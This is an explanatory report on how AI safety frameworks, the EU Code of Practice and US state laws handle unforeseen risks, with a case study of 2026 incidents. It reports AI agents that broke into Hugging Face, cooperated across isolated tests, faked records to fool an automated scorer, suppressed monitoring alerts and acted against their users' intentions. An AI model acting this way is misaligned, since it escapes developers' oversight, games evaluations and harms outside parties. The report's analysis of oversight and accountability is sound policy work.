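The scores also depend on judgement, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and have published the reasoning behind every score. The result for unknown risks is among their more robust findings, since it depends mostly on whether a commitment exists. The scores for Anthropic cover version 2.2 of its policy, not version 3.

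### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose *systemic risk*, roughly the risk of large-scale harm to people or society from the most capable models. A company can show that it complies by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta declined.

The Code names four systemic risks, in Appendix 1.4, that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess:

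- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Under Measure 2.1, signatories must also compile a list of other risks that their models could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They must then analyse the nature and sources of those risks and decide which are systemic. They must consider what they have learned from monitoring their models after release, from serious incidents and from near misses.

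This is stronger than anything Stelling and colleagues found in the companies' own frameworks, because a signatory can't stop at the four named risks. Near misses also count, so a test in which agents tried to escape and failed would be relevant even though nobody was harmed. But companies compile the list largely by gathering and analysing information, and a company could do this carefully and still overlook an ability that no incident or earlier test had revealed.

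#### Where the open-ended testing comes in

Measure 2.2 requires the company to develop scenarios showing how each risk it has identified could lead to harm. These scenarios are close to what this field calls threat models. Measure 3.2 then requires the company to evaluate the model for each of these risks, and the evaluations must include "open-ended testing".

The Code ties this testing to risks already on the company's list. The testing's stated purpose is to improve understanding of a given systemic risk, including by finding unexpected behaviour and the limits of what the model can do. A company that has listed cyber offence must let testers look for surprising ways the model might attack computers, but Measure 3.2 does not require it to let scientists explore the model without a set topic.

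The limit is somewhat flexible. Loss of control is such a broad category that testers exploring it could reasonably try almost anything involving an autonomous agent. A company also has to consider information about its model when it compiles its list of risks, so surprising findings can lead to new entries. Suppose testers exploring cyber offence notice that a model is unusually good at predicting which employees will break security rules. The company could add a manipulation scenario, or list a new risk if the ability threatened something else.

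Testing is most likely to miss dangerous abilities that aren't closely related to any listed risk, such as the insight into genetic data that Barnett and Thiergart imagined. Biological weapons are on the list, so biologists would probably test for abilities they already associate with weapons. Whether they would also test for stranger ones depends on how the company interprets "open-ended".

### What American states count as catastrophic

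California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

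- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

A new kind of danger can fall within this definition if it takes one of those routes. The third is especially broad because it covers any way the model evades control. But the definition leaves out some serious harms. If a chatbot encouraged self-harm in hundreds of users over several months, there would be many separate incidents, and none of the three routes would clearly apply.

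OpenAI's own definition in its *Frontier Governance Framework* is narrower than the one in California's law because it mentions deaths but not serious injuries. However, it has no list of routes, so it could cover a model that contributed to 51 deaths in a way California's legislators hadn't thought of. This makes it better suited to unlisted risks than the law it was meant to satisfy, although OpenAI then limits its current categories to four.

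From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. The department doesn't have to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, set a higher threshold than California's for deaths or serious injuries, at 100, and the same threshold for damage, at $1 billion. Later amendments brought it close to California's approach. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. A shared approach makes compliance easier for companies, but a risk that California overlooked may also be missing from the other two laws.

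### Would any of these texts have covered the July agents?

The events of July 2026 make a good test because only part of what happened was on everyone's list of risks. The break-in at Hugging Face was plainly a cyber risk, although OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says nobody had instructed the agents to target the company.

The harder part to place is the cooperation between agents whose tests were supposed to be isolated from one another.

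| Text | How a new risk gets noticed | What happens then | Closest match to the cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 beta | Continual search for unknown categories | OpenAI considers a new category | Model autonomy |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Periodic reviews and new information | It may become a Research or Tracked Category | Undermining safeguards |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Risk reviews and incident reports | Investigation, and sometimes a report to the authorities | Loss of control |
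| Anthropic, version 3 | Regular Risk Reports | Anthropic can revise its threat models | Sabotage |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 | Analysis of foreseeable harms | Google DeepMind can add a capability level | Instrumental reasoning |
| EU Code | A required list of further risks, informed by near misses | Scenarios and tests for each systemic risk | Loss of control, with collusion as a source |
| California's SB 53 | Developers' frameworks and incident reports | Developers report critical incidents | Evading the developer's control |

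OpenAI anticipated several parts of the episode in version 2 of its framework. It warned that a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy might get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring, which would make every other risk harder to control. The framework's category for undermining safeguards mentions collusion, but its example is a model colluding with another model that is supposed to oversee it. None of the categories mentions cooperation between the agents under test.

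That gap affected what OpenAI measured, because a framework that describes what "a model" can do leads naturally to tests of one agent at a time, as in ExploitGym. Staff saw the message board in May and again in June, but no threshold classed agents leaving one another notes as a serious sign. A named category might have made staff take it more seriously, but it might equally have made no difference, since they already had ordinary security reasons to stop agents from scanning the company's network.

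The *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer, because its definition of loss of control includes evading a developer's controls. But OpenAI applies it to released models and, "in some cases", to internal ones that might get round oversight. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, so whether the framework covers them depends on how OpenAI interprets "in some cases".

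The EU Code has the nearest match of these texts. Its appendix on the sources of systemic risk includes a model's tendency to collude with other AI systems, so a company working through the appendix would have had a reason to ask what its agents might do together.

California's definition of catastrophic risk wouldn't have covered the actual result, since nobody died and the damage was far less than $1 billion. But the state also requires developers to report certain "critical safety incidents". These include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the agents' faked records qualify. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not deception, but the agents that faked their records seem to have been trying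 to fool an automated scorer.

None of these texts specifically required anyone to run hundreds of agents on connected machines and observe their behavior. Under the EU Code, a company could have chosen such an experiment as its open-ended testing for loss of control, but it could also have met the wording by having a few testers explore how a single agent responds to being shut down.

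## Why tests tied to a named harm are easier to act on and enforce

A developer that promised a hacking test can show a regulator the task, the score and the date. If it had instead promised to look for unknown dangers, it would have much less to show, and an outsider would struggle to prove that it hadn't looked hard enough. Companies, auditors and regulators therefore have reasons to prefer threat-model-driven assessment largely regardless of which method finds more dangers.

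### Committing before the result is known

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the ideas behind early safety frameworks, gives one of these reasons in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An *if-then commitment* is a developer's promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes safety frameworks as nested commitments of this kind, nearly all with triggers for cyberattack and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

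Karnofsky's main example is a commitment that applies if a model's advice could give someone with no relevant expertise a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months. Once the commitment applies, the developer may release the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

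People who disagree about how soon such a model will arrive can still agree to this promise, because it requires safeguards when the model arrives and little beyond testing before then. The company also learns which safeguards to start building.

Naming a harm also gives evaluators an ideal experiment to approximate. If the harm is novices building a biological weapon with a model's help, the ideal experiment would give novices equipment and the model, then count how many succeeded. Nobody can run that experiment, but evaluators can have novices work with a harmless pathogen, or record novices getting help from a human expert and check whether the model gives similar answers. Each substitute is cheaper and less realistic than the last, but evaluators know which experiment it approximates. Open-ended exploration doesn't start from a named harm, so evaluators have no such experiment to guide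 them.

CSET points out that companies that define acceptable risk in advance can't easily relax their standards just before a release. The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that companies act as if they had made such commitments years ago. For example, someone in 2020 might have promised to pause if a model seemed deceptive, and models have since seemed deceptive. Promises are easy to invent in hindsight, so this proves little about what companies would have agreed to, but it is a fair illustration of how tolerance for risk can drift when nobody has written down a limit.

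A written promise doesn't guarantee compliance. OpenAI paused only some of its work on Astra when its framework called for a halt, but outsiders could at least compare what the company did with what it had published.

Karnofsky acknowledges that risks nobody has thought of may be more important than those on today's lists. But he argues that many threat models call for the same safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft, and that these would probably help against unlisted risks too. Protection from theft does help against dangers that depend on stealing the model, but it helps much less when the danger comes from an ordinary customer or from agents the developer runs itself.

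### What auditors, regulators and boards can use

An auditor who reruns ExploitGym on the same model with the same settings should capture roughly as many secret strings as the developer did. A large difference would suggest that someone made a mistake. But if the auditor repeated a week of free exploration and found different things, that wouldn't show that the first team did poor work.

Regulators want to compare companies, but fixed tests allow this only if the companies test for the same thing. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* argues that developers often leave their assumptions about the attacker unstated or define them inconsistently. A "novice" might have a month and a laptop in one company's test and a year and a laboratory in another's. The paper proposes that evaluators specify six attributes before testing: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation,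 infrastructure, money and time. Until companies do something similar, a regulator that compares their biology results may be comparing tests that assume different attackers.

Few company directors are biologists, but any of them could follow OpenAI's reasoning when Astra scored 0.40 on a protein test with a threshold of 0.60. The number makes the decision look more precise than it was, since the threshold was provisional, but a director can at least ask why OpenAI chose that threshold. A director would find it harder to question a red teamer's remark that a model seems unusually good at diagnosing failed cell cultures.

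### Findings with no agreed meaning

OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' message board well before the Hugging Face break-in, but nobody had decided beforehand what such a discovery would mean. A score above a threshold, by contrast, would have gone to the committee that reviews such results.

Writing down an odd finding can also create legal trouble. In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke explain that thorough red teaming leaves a long paper trail, which the other side in a later lawsuit could use to show that the company knew about a flaw, especially if the company can't show that it acted on the finding. Companies therefore have a reason not to write such findings down.

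American companies can sometimes keep such records out of court through *attorney-client privilege*, which protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. Most courts ask whether getting legal advice was the communication's main purpose. Records of testing a hiring tool for illegal discrimination could qualify if lawyers directed the testing. General testing with no particular law in mind is harder to protect, so exploratory tests are likely to have weaker protection.

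Eichen and colleagues recommend separating legal testing from ordinary testing, as the retailer Target did after a data breach. Target ran two investigations, and a court treated the one directed by outside lawyers as privileged. They also advise companies to share privileged findings with as few employees as possible and to tell regulators and the public little or nothing about them. No court had ruled on AI red teaming when they wrote, and privilege wouldn't stop opposing lawyers from questioning employees about the underlying facts.

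This may be sound legal advice, but it is bad for exploration, because the engineer who would recognise why a finding matters might be outside the small group allowed to read it. The article is evidence that the incentive exists, but not that AI developers have hidden findings because of it.

### Reproducible and open-ended at once

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* calls for both kinds of testing. Measure 3.2 requires open-ended testing. Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to be reproducible, meaning that others can get consistent results with the same inputs, code and conditions. This applies to evaluations under Measure 3.2, so read literally, the appendix requires exploratory testing to be reproducible too.

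A company can meet that requirement for an individual finding. If a tester saves the prompts, settings and tools, another team can rerun them and see whether the model still misbehaves. But the company can't make the whole search reproducible in the same way, because testers choose each step in response to the last. A search that found nothing is the hardest to reproduce, since it leaves no finding to repeat.

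The Code's rules on thresholds are also stricter for the four risks it names. Under Measure 4.1, companies must set measurable tiers for these risks based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. For other risks that a company identifies, it can use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable, which leaves room for newly discovered dangers that nobody can measure yet.

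METR (2025) lists reproducibility and open-ended testing together in a framework outline based on the Code. Another version of the outline has a separate section on exploration, covering open-ended red teaming and how to integrate the findings. Separating them seems sensible, because a company can then apply strict scientific standards to its measurements without making exploratory testers follow a script.

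#### Five random transcripts

Measure 7.3 partly addresses the gap. For each relevant evaluation, the company must give the EU's AI Office at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. It must also provide any transcripts that materially affect how people understand a risk. A regulator can therefore see details of a fixed test that the score leaves out.

Five samples are enough to show that a task was broken or that a model kept refusing, but they are much less likely to reveal rare misconduct. In AISI's hacking exercise, agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, so five randomly chosen runs would have had about a 35% chance of including at least one. If the behaviour occurred in one run in 1,000, the chance would be about 0.5%.

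The AI Office can ask for a larger random sample, which would help if the office had the staff and computing power to search it. The duty to hand over important transcripts could be more valuable, but the company has to notice them first. Anthropic didn't notice that its models had broken into real companies until it searched old transcripts in July.

The public will see less than the AI Office. CSET notes that the Code requires companies to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

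### What auditing does to the thing audited

Michael Power, an accounting professor, described a more general problem in *The Audit Society* (1997), a book about the spread of auditing through British public life. Auditors can seldom inspect all of an organisation's work directly, so they check its systems for controlling that work. Organisations respond by producing things an auditor can check. The paperwork may stop reflecting the real work, or organisations may change their work to suit the paperwork. In either case, an audit can reassure people without giving them much of the information they wanted.

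Some of what Power described is visible in AI testing, though he wasn't writing about AI. In 2024 Karnofsky observed that the most common dangerous-capability tests were relatively simple, such as questions about biology, because realistic trials took much more time and money. OpenAI requires a tracked risk to be measurable, so its firmest promises also tend to cover dangers it already knows how to test.

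Companies may also train their models to do well on the tests. The Code addresses part of this problem by barring companies from training on outside evaluators' test runs after release without the evaluators' permission, but companies can still train on situations that resemble those runs. Exploration offers some protection because the developer doesn't know what the next tester will try, but a developer can train away a published exploratory finding just as narrowly.

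The third cost is that people may treat a clean report as proof of safety. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* cites David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive evaluations, it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

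The Code itself allows good scores to reduce scrutiny. A company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted one for a given risk if three conditions hold:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- The company knows of no difference between the models, and has no other reasonable grounds, to suggest that the risk has materially increased.

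The company can then skip independent external evaluation for that risk, and needn't give outside evaluators the post-release access the Code otherwise requires. This saves effort on minor updates, when a full assessment would probably add little. But all three conditions depend on what the company already foresees, measures or knows. A model with an unexpected ability could still meet them, and outside evaluators who might have found that ability would have less chance to look for it.

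### Pressure to find and report problems

Other rules discourage companies from skipping tests. As CMS's *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence* explains, the EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing. A company covered by that duty can't avoid creating records by telling its red team to write nothing down.

The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

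| What the model helped cause | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These duties depend on what happened, so they apply even if no threat model predicted the cause. The company must eventually analyse the root cause and report any near misses that seem connected. Under the Code, reporting isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies somewhat more willing to report, but that assurance doesn't bind an American court.

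#### California's case against OpenAI

California has put pressure on OpenAI without relying on a list of AI risks. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in and then served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November and accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

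The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public-nuisance law, which protects rights that a community shares. A state could sue under such general laws over a danger that no safety framework had named.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew of.

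Some of the state's evidence comes from what OpenAI chose to publish. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published.

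The clearest way for other developers to reduce their legal risk is to act on their findings and keep a record of what they did. A cautious lawyer might instead advise publishing less, to give the state less material for a case. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs, monitoring its experiments poorly and disclosing too little, so ignoring problems wouldn't be safe either. The court hasn't yet decided the case, and its decision will affect how strong the incentive to act on findings becomes.

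The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court could count violations differently, but an order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models, or to give up profits, would probably matter more.

#### Protecting outsiders who report flaws

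Outside researchers who find a flaw may worry that the developer will sue them or cut off their access. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise proposals from 34 specialists in machine learning, law, security, social science and policy. The full paper, *Position* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025), calls for standard flaw reports and agreed rules of engagement for researchers. It also calls for developers to run broad disclosure programmes that protect researchers legally, and for a shared system that passes reports to everyone a flaw might affect. Sharing reports matters because a trick that gets past one company's safeguards often works on another's models.

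These proposals would suit exploration well, because a broad programme could accept a finding that fits no existing category, and a standard report would get it to someone who has to respond. The report wouldn't establish how dangerous the finding is, so developers would still need experts to assess it. Reports about biological weapons would also need a restricted channel, because sharing them widely could spread dangerous information.

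The Code contains a limited version of this protection. Companies that sign it promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing confidential data. The company normally can't delay publication of findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them. But the promise appears in a passage about evaluators the company selects and gives access to, so it may not protect a student who happens to find a flaw while using a chatbot.

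### Holding exploration to account

Exploratory testing would be easier to enforce if companies had to account for how they searched, even though they can't promise what they will find. People have tried parts of this approach, but mostly separately.

| Proposal | What the developer would commit to | How far anyone has tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol fixed beforehand | Who tests, for how long, with what access, and who judges the findings | OpenAI published much of this for its gpt-oss-20b challenge |
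| Logged effort | A record of sessions, tools, hours and results | Software teams do this, and the Code requires companies to report what access and resources evaluators had |
| Stated coverage | Which subjects testers explored, and how often they found planted problems | Researchers have planted behaviours in models to test their search methods |
| Independent review | Access for outsiders to check the record and the conclusions | METR did this for part of the Hugging Face incident |

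#### Protocols and logs

In medicine and economics, researchers can publish a *pre-analysis plan*, which commits them to a way of analysing a trial before they see the results. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* proposes that evaluators similarly commit to their assumptions about attackers in advance. Exploratory testers can't list every question beforehand, but they can specify the conditions of the search and promise to report every session. This would stop a company from quietly leaving out sessions with awkward results. It wouldn't stop the company from choosing testers who are unlikely to find anything, so the protocol should also state the testers' expertise.

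Software testers can log exploratory work using *session-based test management*, which Jonathan and James Bach developed around 2000. A tester works for a fixed, uninterrupted period with a short charter, writes up what happened and discusses it with a manager. AI red teams could easily copy this. But if regulators rewarded hours alone, companies would have a reason to buy cheap hours, and might get the kind of repetition that Anthropic got from its crowdworkers. Answers to Feffer and colleagues' questions for organisers would add the information that a count of hours leaves out.

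#### Coverage and outside review

Stating coverage is probably the most informative of the four, because it addresses whether the search would have found a danger. An outside body could choose several behaviours, have the developer plant them in copies of the model, and see how many the explorers found without being told about them. The fewer they found, the weaker the evidence of safety from a clean result on the real model. The test would take time, and the developer would need to keep the planted behaviours secret from its own red team.

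METR has made the most detailed proposal for independent review. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally they would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

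METR's own inquiry at OpenAI was narrower, but it still challenged the company's account of the agents' goals. METR's May 2026 report had also shown that outsiders could collect evidence across companies. With access to internal models and non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

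Independent review conflicts with the legal advice to keep findings within a small group, because showing a privileged record to outsiders can forfeit the privilege, sometimes for related documents as well. Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by limiting how courts use records of good-faith exploration. The rule would have to be narrow, because if it covered everything a company learned during testing, a state would find it much harder to show that the company had seen a warning and ignored it.
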